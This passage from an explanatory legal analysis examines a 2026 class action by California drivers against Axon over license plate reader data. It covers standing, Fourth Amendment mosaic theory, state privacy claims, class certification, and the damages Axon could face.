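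The vote was 5 to 4. Under the majority's rule, a violation of a statute isn't enough by itself. The injury must closely resemble one that courts have traditionally recognized, but it needn't be physical or financial. The majority listed the disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion as examples of injuries that are neither.

Axon can argue that a plate record nobody has looked at is like the letter in the drawer. The drivers have a good reply, because the Court compared Ramirez's claim to defamation, which requires that someone else see the statement. Intrusion upon seclusion doesn't require that, because the prying itself is the wrong. If recording a driver's movements is enough like that kind of prying, the injury happens when the camera captures the plate and the database stores the record. Whether drivers have a legally protected privacy interest in trips on public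 roads is a separate, difficult question, and the answer will also affect standing.

*TransUnion* is more troublesome for the claim about the missing policy. The class also complained that the company had mailed them required information in the wrong format. The majority rejected that claim for everyone except Ramirez because there was no evidence that the others had opened the mail, or that the right format would have changed what they did. A federal judge could reject the claims of drivers who never looked for Axon's policy for much the same reason.

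The drivers could answer with older Supreme Court decisions that let people sue when the government withheld information the public was entitled to. In *TransUnion*, the Court distinguished those cases because they involved laws that require disclosure to the public at large. California's plate reader law does require this, so the comparison is reasonable. But the majority also said the *TransUnion* plaintiffs had shown no "downstream consequences" from failing to get the information, and lower courts often look for such consequences even when a law requires public disclosure.

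The loss of information is the drivers' best theory of harm under the California statute, because it succeeded in *Bartholomew*. Being tracked is their better theory in federal court because it resembles a traditional injury, though a similar theory failed under the statute in *Mata*. The drivers can use both, since standing and the statute's harm requirement are separate tests. They would have to connect the tracking to the violation, probably by arguing that the law allows an operator to collect plate data only if it publishes a policy.

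### How the Ninth Circuit has treated privacy claims

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has been fairly open to privacy suits. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), users sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. They alleged that Facebook had made templates of their faces from photos without consent and without a public policy on how long it would keep them. The court held that the users had standing without showing that anyone had misused the templates. The case is probably the most useful precedent for the drivers because it partly concerned a missing public policy and involved technology that can identify people on a large scale.

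That case is older than *TransUnion*, however, and a face template is more personal than a license plate. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, was stricter about standing under the same Illinois law in *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a case about fingerprint-scanning vending machines. It held that a worker could sue over the lack of consent but not over the company's failure to publish a retention policy. The judges reasoned that the company owed that duty to the public in general, and that the worker hadn't shown that breaking it injured her in particular. Axon will presumably cite this decision, though it doesn't bind courts in California.

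The Ninth Circuit has demanded more of plaintiffs since *TransUnion*. In *Phillips v. US Customs and Border Protection* (2023), it held that the government didn't concretely injure journalists and others merely by keeping allegedly illegal records on them. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (August 2025), it rejected a woman's suit over software that had recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet supply website. She had to show that the recording resembled a specific traditional wrong, rather than invoke privacy in general, and the court thought it was more like a store clerk watching shoppers.

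The number of times Axon's cameras recorded a driver may matter a lot. A single recording of a car on a public road reveals about as much as a clerk learns by seeing a shopper in an aisle, so *Popa* is an obvious case for Axon to cite. But a clerk doesn't note the time and place of each visit to hundreds of stores and keep the notes for a year. A plaintiff recorded three times resembles the shopper in *Popa*, whereas one with a thousand dated locations has a much better claim to have been tracked. *Mata*'s threshold of 15 reads was an attempt to draw a similar line, though a court could easily find that too low.

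As of *Popa*, the tracking claims seem to have a reasonable chance of passing the standing test if the complaint describes the records in detail. A claim based only on the missing policy seems more likely to fail than pass, though a driver who had searched for the policy would have somewhat better odds. The Ninth Circuit may have refined its approach in 2026.

Other federal courts have dismissed suits over vehicle data for lack of standing, but the details vary widely. Bloomberg Law's *Parking Management Firm Sheds Vehicle Data Collection Suit* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a judge in southern Florida ruled against a driver who had received a parking bill by mail. The driver owed the money, so paying it wasn't an injury. That reasoning has very little bearing on a driver who complains that Axon recorded his movements.

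### What happens if standing fails

If the federal court dismissed the case for lack of standing, the drivers could file the claim again in a California state court, because the dismissal would mean only that the federal court has no power to decide it. The drivers started this suit in federal court, so there is no state case to send it back to. When a defendant has moved a suit from state court to federal court, as happened with part of the Flock litigation, the federal court would normally send it back instead of dismissing it.

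If Axon persuades the judge that the drivers have no federal standing, it may face the same claims before a state judge who is free to follow *Bartholomew*. To move that suit to federal court, Axon would have to show that the drivers had standing after all. Axon may therefore put more effort into arguing that nobody was "harmed" within the meaning of section 1798.90.54. A win on that ground could end the statutory claim altogether.

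In *Jones v. Ford Motor Company* (2023), drivers alleged that their cars had copied and stored their text messages in violation of Washington State's privacy law. The Ninth Circuit held that they had standing but ruled against them because the Washington law required an injury to a person's business, person or reputation. California's word "harmed" is broader, but the case shows that passing the federal test for standing isn't enough to meet a state statute's own injury requirement.

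Axon can't avoid the standing question, though, because federal judges have to check their own jurisdiction even if neither side raises the issue. If Axon raises it, the company can submit evidence such as search logs, which it normally couldn't do in a motion that only tests the allegations. Logs showing that nobody had ever searched for the plaintiffs' plates would help Axon, but relying on them would also give the drivers a reason to ask for the rest of the logs much sooner than usual.

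In state court, the drivers wouldn't have to satisfy Article III, but they may still have to show an injury. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court required a concrete injury from a job applicant who had sued over the wording of a background check form. Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, says another appeals court relied on *Limon* in a later case about notices from credit reporting agencies. The group represented the plaintiffs in that case when they asked the state's highest court for review, and it argues that *Limon* was wrong. Axon could cite both decisions, but *Bartholomew* is more relevant because it interprets the harm requirement in the plate reader law.

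A second filing could come too late for some claims, since Gibbs Mura says drivers have three years to sue and the proposed class goes back to 2023. California courts can pause the deadline when a plaintiff first sues in another court in good faith and the defendant knows about the claim. The California Supreme Court did this in *Addison v. State of California* (1978), after a federal court had dismissed the plaintiffs' suit for lack of jurisdiction. The pause would probably apply to the named drivers, but it's less certain that it would cover everyone else in the proposed class. Some drivers could therefore lose their oldest claims if the dispute over standing takes a long time.

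## Is there a right to privacy in where one drives on public roads?

A single trip past a camera on a public road almost certainly isn't private under American law. Courts are much less settled on whether a record of months of trips is private. The drivers' argument that being tracked is itself an injury depends on how courts treat such records, as would any general privacy claims in the Axon complaint. The claim under the plate reader law doesn't depend on this, because the statute requires a policy whether or not drivers expect privacy.

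### A plate anyone can read

California makes drivers display their plates so that other people can read them, and anyone, including a police officer, can write down the number of a passing car. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden radio beeper to help them follow a suspect's car, and the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The Ninth Circuit similarly held in *United States v. Diaz-Castaneda* (2007) that an officer who looks up a plate in a government database hasn't carried out a search.

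Axon can build on these cases. If an officer may stand on a corner and note the plates that go by, a city presumably may use a camera to do the same, and may put cameras on 64 corners. Each record holds only what anyone on the sidewalk could have seen, and it's not obvious how collecting public facts makes them private.

The usual reply, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, is that a long record reveals things no single sighting does. One plate read near a cancer clinic means little, since the driver may have been going to the bakery next door, but reads on the same street every Tuesday morning for three months suggest treatment.

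The effort required to track someone also matters. Following one car for a month used to take a team of officers, so police did it only in serious cases, and everyone else could assume that nobody was tracking them. With a plate database, police can pick a driver today and look up where the car was last month. This seems the stronger half of the reply because it explains why the law might treat a database differently from an officer with a notebook.

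The theory's main weakness is that nobody has a good way to decide how many plate reads make a mosaic. A judge could draw the line at 15 or 500, and a police department could cross it just by adding cameras.

### Jones and Carpenter

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police and the FBI put a GPS tracker on a Jeep driven by a suspected drug dealer and followed it for 28 days without a valid warrant, collecting more than 2,000 pages of location data. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but the majority opinion relied on the fact that police had physically attached the device to the car. Drivers can't use that reasoning against plate cameras, which never touch the car.

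Two other opinions in the case help them more. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, argued that four weeks of tracking violated the suspect's expectation of privacy even without the physical contact. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, largely agreed. Five justices therefore accepted some form of the mosaic argument, though not in the opinion that decided the case. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, objected that Alito hadn't explained why four weeks was clearly too long.

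The Supreme Court accepted the argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of store robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's cell phone location records from phone companies without a warrant. The records had 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The Court held, 5 to 4, that getting at least seven days of such records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people keep an expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, even in public and even when a company holds the records.

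Both sides can use *Carpenter* in a dispute over plate readers. Roberts stressed that police could retrace almost anyone's past movements, and a plate database allows that too. Each phone record in the case narrowed the suspect's location only to an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, whereas a plate read shows the exact street corner. But a phone goes indoors with its owner and reports its position all day, while a plate reader records a car only when it passes. Roberts also wrote that the decision didn't call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

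The Ninth Circuit seems not to have decided how *Carpenter* applies to a city's plate readers. It came close in *United States v. Yang* (2020), after a postal inspector found a mail theft suspect's rental car by searching a commercial plate database. The majority ruled against the suspect because the rental was overdue. Judge Carlos Bea reached the same result because the search had revealed only one location.

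In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the city's collection of location data from rental scooters, partly because many people ride the same scooter, so its movements don't show where any one rider goes over time. A car usually has the same few drivers for years, so drivers have a stronger argument than the scooter riders did.

### The Norfolk case

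The most developed lawsuit over a city's plate readers is in Norfolk, Virginia. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city in October 2024, represented by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Norfolk's police had about 172 Flock cameras at the time and didn't need a warrant to search the records. The two drivers argued that the whole system amounted to a warrantless search.

The cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months and Arrington's 325 times, according to WHRO (2026), the local public broadcaster. That is about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day, well below the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*. The police couldn't search all 475 at once, because the system deletes old records. Under a Virginia law that took effect in July 2025, police generally have to delete them after 21 days. At Schmidt's rate, that would leave about 73 in the database.

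Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead in February 2025, finding that the drivers' allegations could amount to a violation under *Carpenter*. After seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city. *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026), a notice from Norfolk's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, dates the decision to January 27, 2026. He concluded that the cameras don't capture the whole of a person's movements, according to *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, an account from the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that backs the drivers.

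In Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk’s license plate reader use constitutional*, a city spokesperson called the police's use of the cameras "fully compliant with the Constitution." Davis was more cautious, calling a definitive answer "elusive" and writing that "at least in Norfolk, Virginia, the answer is: not today." A city that had more cameras or kept data longer could therefore lose under the same approach, and so could Norfolk if it expanded its network.

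Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. Soyfer and Frommer (2026) made the appellants' case in *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13, and EFF and the ACLU filed a brief supporting the appeal. No decision on the appeal has been found.

A Fourth Circuit precedent helps the drivers. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the court ruled against a program in which planes photographed most of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day. The planes didn't fly at night, and each person was only a dot in the pictures, but the court held that the gaps didn't make the program lawful. Norfolk's best answer is that the planes could follow somebody from block to block, while its cameras record a car only at scattered points. The appeal seems closer than one would expect from the trial ruling alone.

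When Soyfer and Frommer filed their brief, the Supreme Court was due to decide *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerns police demands for Google's location data on every phone near a crime scene. That decision could widen or narrow *Carpenter*, and the Norfolk case would follow it.

### The suits in San Jose and San Diego

San Jose faces two suits. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California filed the first in Santa Clara County Superior Court in November 2025, on behalf of an immigrant rights group and a Muslim civil rights group whose staff drive around the city. EFF says the suit relies on the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and its guarantee of privacy. The groups object to officers searching the stored records without a warrant, so the city might be able to keep its cameras even if it lost.

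Three residents filed the second lawsuit, a federal class action under the Fourth Amendment, in April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026). They count 474 cameras. On another page about the case, the Institute for Justice says officials searched the database an average of 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025, which comes to about 2.8 million in six months. Thousands of government employees across California can access the records.

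San Jose kept its license plate reads for a year when EFF and the ACLU sued, but it had cut that to 30 days by the time of the federal suit. The change weakens the drivers' argument in both cases because officers can now look back only a month.

The San Diego suit asks for much more. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the city's use of plate readers and order all the streetlight cameras taken down and the data deleted, according to *ACLU sues city of San Diego and SDPD* (2026), a news report reposted by PANA, a local refugee organization. They filed the suit in San Diego Superior Court on September 29, 2026, and allege that the city has at least 500 plate readers, according to KESQ's *San Diego, SDPD sued over automated license plate readers* (2026).

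None of the three California suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether the searches are constitutional. The Norfolk decision doesn't bind the courts hearing them. The two state suits also have an advantage, because California courts have sometimes read the state constitution more broadly than the federal one. In *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), the California Supreme Court protected bank records from warrantless police requests, which the US Supreme Court refused to do under the Fourth Amendment two years later.

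### How often does a network record one car?

Drivers in Westchester County, north of New York City, filed a class action against the county police on June 9, 2026. The suit relies on New York's constitution and claims that the police exceeded their authority under state law, according to *Umemoto v. Westchester County Police Department*, a summary by the Knight Institute, a Columbia University group that helped bring the suit. The county has nearly 600 plate readers, and the suit concerns 1.6 billion scans, according to ABC News' *Motorists sue Westchester County over 1.6 billion license plate scans* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Policing Project's *Westchester Drivers Sue County Police Department Over Mass Vehicle Surveillance System* (2026) that the system adds hundreds of millions of records a year.

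About a million people live in the county, so the total equals roughly 1,600 scans per resident. This average is a poor measure of how often any one car is scanned, because many of the scans must be of commuters and trucks passing through, and some residents don't drive. The Norfolk counts are better evidence. At the same daily rate, the cameras there would photograph Schmidt's car almost 1,300 times in a year.

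An earlier criminal case from Westchester shows what such a database can reveal. Forbes reported in 2023 that AI software had flagged a car there for its travel history, which included nine trips from Massachusetts to parts of New York in about ten months, with short stays. Police stopped the car and found crack cocaine, a gun and cash. No single read of the car's plate would have looked suspicious. Police can reasonably call the case a success, but the software had to analyze the movements of many innocent drivers to find this car.

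Judges may want to compare networks by how densely they cover a city. Dividing the number of cameras by the land area gives a rough measure:

| Place | Plate readers | Land area (square miles) | Readers per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk | 172 | 53 | 3.2 |
| San Jose | 474 | 178 | 2.7 |
| San Diego | 500 | 326 | 1.5 |
| Hayward (Axon) | 64 | 46 | 1.4 |
| Westchester County | 600 | 431 | 1.4 |

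San Jose and San Diego have far more cameras than Norfolk but fewer per square mile, so opponents of their programs can't distinguish the Norfolk ruling by camera count alone. Cameras per square mile is a crude measure of surveillance, though. A few cameras on the only roads out of a neighborhood can record nearly everyone who lives there, and San Jose's old one-year retention period would have compensated for a much lower density of cameras.

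The comparison with Norfolk isn't encouraging for the drivers suing Axon. If a judge thought Norfolk's network was too sparse to reveal the whole of a person's movements, Hayward's would probably seem even sparser. The plaintiffs count more than 1,000 Axon cameras, but that is across all of California, and many drivers may have passed only one or two.

### Why most of this law doesn't reach companies

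The Fourth Amendment limits what governments do. In *Carpenter*, phone companies had collected the location records for their own business. The decision restricted when police could get those records but didn't stop the companies from keeping them. A ruling that San Jose's police need a warrant would likewise restrict the police, without making the company that supplies the cameras liable to drivers.

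Private companies that act jointly with the government are an exception. Axon's defense that it handles data only on behalf of the police would help the drivers here, because it makes the company sound rather like part of the police operation. But a government contract usually isn't enough. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school hadn't acted as the government when it fired employees, even though nearly all its money came from public funds. The drivers would also have to show that the police conduct itself was unconstitutional. None of the published accounts suggests that they are trying to use this exception.

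The city cases could still affect Axon indirectly. If courts required a warrant to search old plate reads, Axon would probably have to build that step into its software, and the stored records would be less useful to police. The rulings would also influence how a California judge thinks about drivers' expectations of privacy in a suit against a company.

### The two privacy claims that do reach companies

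In California, drivers can bring two general privacy claims against companies, one under the state constitution and one for intrusion upon seclusion. Gibbs Mura used both against Flock, but neither Stenlund nor any other published account shows whether the suit against Axon includes them.

California voters added privacy to their constitution in 1972. Supporters warned in the official ballot argument about businesses as well as government "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information about us." In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), a case about drug tests for college athletes, the California Supreme Court held that the right applies to private organizations but ruled against the athletes. Under *Hill*, a plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of it. The defendant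 can still win by showing that a legitimate interest justified what it did, unless the plaintiff shows that a less intrusive method would have worked.

The ballot argument gives the drivers a good case that they have a protected privacy interest. A reasonable expectation of privacy is harder to show because they were driving on public roads. But under *Hill*, advance notice can reduce the privacy people may reasonably expect, so the lack of a policy could help the drivers here too. Axon could answer that everybody knows police use cameras, and that the cities discussed theirs in public meetings.

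Intrusion upon seclusion is an older claim that courts developed without a statute. It requires an intentional intrusion into a private place, conversation or matter, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Courts often consider it together with the constitutional claim because the tests overlap. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a children's home hid a camera in an office to catch whoever was viewing pornography there at night. The California Supreme Court found that he had intruded on the privacy of the two employees who worked there by day. The court still ruled against them because he had a good reason, used the camera only after hours and never recorded them.

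Axon's cameras run day and night and record everyone, which makes them much less targeted than the director's camera. But they film streets rather than a closed office. Companies have also won cases over data that seemed private to the people it described. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a store used customers' ZIP codes to find their home addresses, and a California appeals court called this routine commercial behavior. But the Ninth Circuit let both privacy claims proceed in *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), where Facebook had allegedly followed users around the web after they logged out. It did so partly because of the amount of data and because Facebook had suggested to users that it wouldn't do this.

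The ruling for DRN in *Mata* doesn't settle either claim, since Mata sued only under the plate reader law. As with standing, drivers with hundreds of recorded locations would have a much better chance of getting past a motion to dismiss than those with a handful. Later in the case, Axon could point to the crimes its cameras help solve, and the drivers could reply that deleting unmatched reads sooner would keep much of that benefit. To answer them, Axon would need evidence of how often police solve cases with reads more than a few days or weeks old.

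## Who could be in the class, and what could the case cost Axon?

The statute's minimum award is $2,500 per driver, so the damages would matter little to Axon if the case stays with a few named drivers. If the court certified a class of a million drivers, the minimum awards could total $2.5 billion, though Axon would almost certainly pay far less.

### What the judge would have to find

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests for class certification. The group must be too large for everyone to sue together, and its members must share at least one legal or factual question. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the group, and they and their lawyers must represent it adequately. If the class seeks money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute. The plaintiffs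 must prove all this with evidence, so the decision often comes a year or more into a case. In Mata's case against DRN, it took about two years.

The drivers should pass the size test easily. Their claims also raise some of the same important questions: whether Axon is an operator, whether it posted a policy, and what it knew. The answers should be the same for nearly every driver, unless police departments' contracts differ a lot.

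Whether the drivers all suffered the same harm is a harder question. If the judge follows *Bartholomew*, the missing policy harmed everyone in the same way and one ruling can cover the whole class, but under *Mata* each driver may have to show something more, such as an officer looking up the plate without a good reason. Axon can therefore use *Mata* both to attack the claim and to argue that the drivers are too different to form a class. A class limited to people whose plates someone had searched for might survive, but it would be much smaller.

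California courts have disagreed over whether a class suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act must show a concrete injury. Proskauer's *Employer May Pursue Contractual Interference Claims Against Competitor for Raiding Employees* describes a suit in which the trial judge certified a class, then decertified it because of *Limon*, which read the act to require such an injury. An appeals court rejected that reading and reversed the decertification.

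The drivers' lawyers also face a trade-off in choosing plaintiffs. A driver who looked for Axon's policy is more likely to have standing, but hardly any other drivers will have looked for it, so Axon could argue that this plaintiff isn't typical of the class.

Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs standing to recover damages. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge may certify a class that includes some uninjured people, but it dismissed the case in June 2025 without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit allows such classes as long as shared questions outweigh individual ones.

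Axon is unlikely to defeat class certification just by arguing that the damages would be too large. In *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge couldn't refuse to certify a class on the ground that the damages would be enormous compared with the harm. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), it upheld a class of Facebook users under the Illinois biometric law, despite billions of dollars in possible damages. Unlike many consumer companies, Axon also has no arbitration clause to enforce, because drivers never signed a contract with it.

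### A plate belongs to a car

The proposed class consists of drivers, but a plate reader records cars. If a couple shares a car and a camera reads its plate 200 times, the record doesn't show which of them was driving each time. A driver may also be using a car that belongs to a parent, an employer or a rental company.

The plaintiffs in the federal San Jose case face the same difficulty. They want to represent residents who drove vehicles that the city's cameras photographed after April 15, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*. A class of registered owners would be easier to identify, but it would include some who rarely drive their own cars and leave out people who borrow one every day. It would also have to exclude companies, because the plate reader law gives "an individual" the right to sue.

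To find the owners, someone would have to match the plates to state vehicle records. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act allows states to release these records for use in court cases. In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), however, the Supreme Court held that lawyers can't use that exception to recruit clients, so Gibbs Mura would probably wait for certification and a court order. Notifying drivers about the surveillance would itself intrude on their privacy, because it would attach names to their plates. An outside administrator could limit this by working from a list of plates without times or places.

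The drivers don't have to solve all of this before certification. In *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about cooking oil, for which most buyers had no receipts, the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs needn't first show an easy way to identify every class member. Rule 23 requires individual notice only for members whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort, and advertisements can reach others. Top Class Actions reported that people with California plates had received notices in the DRN case and could opt out by letter.

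Deleted records are a bigger problem. If a police department deletes plate reads after 30 days, its database won't show that a camera recorded a driver in 2024. Drivers could swear in a claim form that they regularly used a certain road, but a judge might not accept that as enough proof to award $2,500. Lost records could reduce the number of people who get paid, even if they don't prevent class certification.

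Now that the drivers have sued, Axon has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. But keeping every read would store millions of drivers' movements for longer than the police chose, which is roughly what the plaintiffs object to. The judge could instead have Axon save only each plate, the number of times it was read, and the dates of the first and last reads. Axon already runs software on plate entries in customers' databases to study reading errors, so making such a list seems technically feasible.

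### Why the class starts in 2023

California's Code of Civil Procedure sets a three-year limit for most claims that a statute creates. The drivers sued on November 3, 2026, so that limit would reach back to November 3, 2023. This fits the starting year and Gibbs Mura's advice to drivers, but it isn't conclusive because Stenlund gives only the year. If the class begins on January 1, 2023, the lawyers must have had another reason for that date or be relying on a longer limit.

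The class against DRN went back to June 2017, although Mata sued in 2021, so that judge evidently didn't apply a strict three-year cutoff when he certified it. (The limit under California's Unfair Competition Law is four years, but Mata sued only under the plate reader law.)

Axon may argue for a shorter time limit, since California allows only one year to sue for a statutory penalty. According to Justia's *California Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, an appeals court applied that limit to a remedy under the state's car finance law in *Pompey v. Bank of Stockton*. The court called the remedy a penalty because it applied regardless of fault or actual damages and left judges little discretion.

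The $2,500 minimum has one of those features, since a driver's actual loss can be much smaller. But the plate reader law requires that the defendant "knowingly" caused harm, and it leaves the award to the judge. It also calls the money liquidated damages and lists punitive damages separately. Three years seems the better reading, though Axon has a respectable argument against it.

A one-year limit would cut the three-year period by two-thirds but would probably exclude a much smaller share of the drivers. Most of Axon's fixed cameras are recent, and many of the people its patrol-car cameras recorded in 2024 have presumably also driven past an Axon camera in the past year.

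### The $5 million demand

Stenlund reports that the plaintiffs want more than $5 million in damages. That figure is almost certainly the minimum needed to bring the case in federal court. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a federal court can hear a class action based on state law if the members' claims add up to more than $5 million, the class has at least 100 members, and at least one member is from a different state than a defendant. Axon is based in Arizona and the drivers are in California, so the last condition should be easy to meet. No published account quotes the relevant sentence of the complaint, so the lawyers could also have named $5 million as the sum they want.

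Five million dollars would make little sense as the total for the case. Spread over a million drivers, it would come to $5 each, before legal fees. At $2,500 each, 2,001 drivers would be enough to pass the $5 million threshold. The figure also doesn't limit what the drivers could recover, because a federal judge can generally award what the evidence supports even if the complaint asked for less.

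### What $2,500 a driver adds up to

Lawyers disagree about what the $2,500 applies to. Gibbs Mura tells drivers it is the minimum "per violation," while Manatt calls it a "per-person" minimum. If each scan counted as a violation, the total would be much higher. The table shows the totals for one award per driver and for 15 awards per driver, one for each read that Mata's class required.

| Drivers | One award each | One award per scan, 15 scans each |
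|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $25 million | $375 million |
| 100,000 | $250 million | $3.75 billion |
| 1 million | $2.5 billion | $37.5 billion |

Axon's revenue in 2024 was about $2.1 billion. Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car 475 times. If he had a claim under California's law, he would be owed almost $1.2 million if damages are counted per scan.

The wording of the plate reader law supports one award per person. A harmed individual can sue for "actual damages, but not less than" $2,500, as McGuireWoods quotes it. Actual damages are normally a single total for everything a plaintiff lost, and the $2,500 is the minimum for that total. California lawmakers have been clearer when they wanted to multiply the amount. The state's wiretapping law, which Manatt says practitioners compare with the plate reader law, sets damages of $5,000 "per violation."

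Gibbs Mura could reply that the law lets people sue over "a violation," so each violation supports its own claim. Even then, the missing policy looks like one continuing failure, and photographing a car isn't a violation in itself. A driver might get separate awards for a missing policy, poor security and missing access logs, for a total of $7,500, but one award per scan would be much harder to justify.

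Illinois shows what can happen when a court takes that step. Its biometric law allowed damages "for each violation," and in 2023 the state's highest court held that the burger chain White Castle broke the law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024, Illinois lawmakers limited damages to one recovery per person, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases, according to McGuireWoods' *Password Protected*. California's plate reader law doesn't contain the "for each violation" wording that led to the problem in Illinois.

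On top of the $2,500, the court may award the drivers' legal fees and, for willful or reckless violations, punitive damages. Punitive damages seem unlikely for the missing policy alone, because it is still unsettled whether a supplier needs one.

### Why Axon would probably pay much less

Under the statute, a court "may" award damages. Judges have read the same word in similar laws as giving them discretion, so a driver who wins might not automatically get $2,500.

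The Constitution also limits the size of statutory awards. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each to two passengers whom a railroad had overcharged by 66 cents apiece. The Court said a statutory award violates due process only if it is wildly out of proportion to the offense. That is hard for a defendant to show, and a court would probably uphold $2,500 for one driver.

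Total damages can be unconstitutionally large even when the amount for each violation is acceptable. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 illegal robocalls, which at $500 a call came to about $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether that total was unconstitutional. If Axon owed billions over a missing web page, it would have a good argument for a reduction, but it could make that argument only after losing on nearly everything else.

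Most such cases settle well before then. A settlement would remove Axon's small risk of a ruinous judgment and the drivers' large risk of getting nothing. If both sides thought the drivers had a one-in-ten chance of winning the full amount for 100,000 people, the claim would be worth about $25 million, ignoring legal costs.

That is close to the $27.5 million settlement Gibbs Mura obtained from Thomson Reuters, which the firm cites in its release about the Flock suit. The case was over CLEAR, a database of personal details from public and private records that Thomson Reuters sells access to for police and businesses. The money would have covered the $2,500 minimum for only 11,000 people. CLEAR has information on most adults in California, so the amount per person was tiny, though people who file claims get more when others don't. The settlement is a useful guide to what this law firm might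 accept, but it is probably low for Axon, because the plaintiffs in the CLEAR case relied on general claims without a fixed minimum.

Two other settlements are closer in that respect. Facebook paid $650 million in the *Patel* case, roughly 9% of the minimum that its class of about 6.9 million users could have claimed at $1,000 each. In *Kehoe v. Fidelity Federal Bank*, a Florida bank had bought 565,600 names and addresses from the state's motor vehicle records to advertise car loans. The bank could have owed $1.4 billion under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which has nearly the same $2,500 clause as the plate reader law. It settled for $50 million, or about 3.5% of that.

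The same percentages would give about $9 million to $24 million for 100,000 drivers and $90 million to $235 million for a million. The range is very rough because it comes from two cases, and Facebook settled only after losing its appeal over the class. If *Mata* prevails, Axon might pay only a small sum to the named plaintiffs, or nothing.

### What a court order could require

The drivers also want an injunction, a court order that Rule 23 makes it easier to certify a class to seek. Axon must have acted the same way toward the whole group, but the judge doesn't have to arrange for each member to be notified. In a ruling published on Justia, a federal judge certified a limited class seeking an injunction under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act. The drivers would still need standing to seek one, but those who regularly pass Axon's cameras can argue that the problem is continuing.

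The simplest order would require Axon to publish a policy, which would cost it almost nothing compared with the damages. A stricter order could require Axon to log the reason for every search, or to stop processing plates for any California police department without its own policy.

Deleting the data is a much bigger request. The San Diego plaintiffs also want deletion, but they sued the city that runs the cameras. Axon says the police departments that use its cameras own the records, but those departments aren't known to be defendants in this suit. A judge would probably want to hear from them before ordering Axon to erase records that prosecutors may need. An order to delete old reads that match no hotlist or open case seems more realistic, but still less likely than an order to post a policy.

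An order limiting how Axon combines data in Fusus might cost the company the most, because combining data is a large part of what it sells. The claim about the missing policy gives a judge little reason to issue such an order. To get it, the drivers would need to win on a broader privacy claim, if their complaint includes one.

### What Axon has to tell investors

Axon's annual reports warn investors in general terms about the costs of privacy laws and data breaches, as most technology companies' reports do. No known filing estimates a loss from this suit or from plate reader claims, which isn't surprising a month after the drivers sued.

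Federal securities rules require a company to describe important lawsuits, but it can generally leave out a damages claim worth less than 10% of its current assets. Accounting rules require the company to set money aside once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. Axon's next annual report is due around the start of March 2027. Unless Axon has settled by then, the report will probably contain at most a short description of the case and a statement that the company intends to defend itself.

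### The next procedural steps

The court must first settle which judge and lawyers will handle the case. Under the Northern District of California's procedure for related cases, either side could ask to have it assigned to Judge Chhabria, who has the merged Flock litigation. The defendants are different, but both cases depend on whether a supplier to the police is an operator. If other law firms file similar suits against Axon, the judge may also have to pick lead lawyers, as Chhabria did.

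Axon could also ask the judge to pause the case if the California Supreme Court has taken up *Mata*. The judge would have good reason to agree, since the court's ruling could decide both the main claim and class certification. A pause would make it more important to save the plate records, which would otherwise keep expiring.

If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, Axon may seek summary judgment against the named plaintiffs to try to end the case before a class is certified. The side that loses on certification has 14 days from the decision to ask the Ninth Circuit for an immediate appeal, which the court can refuse. The judge would have to find any class settlement fair, reasonable and adequate, and drivers could object to it.

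All of this could easily take until 2029. Mata's case went from filing to a scheduled trial in about three years, and the appeals court ruled on it two years after that.

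## What do plate readers achieve, and what has gone wrong with them?

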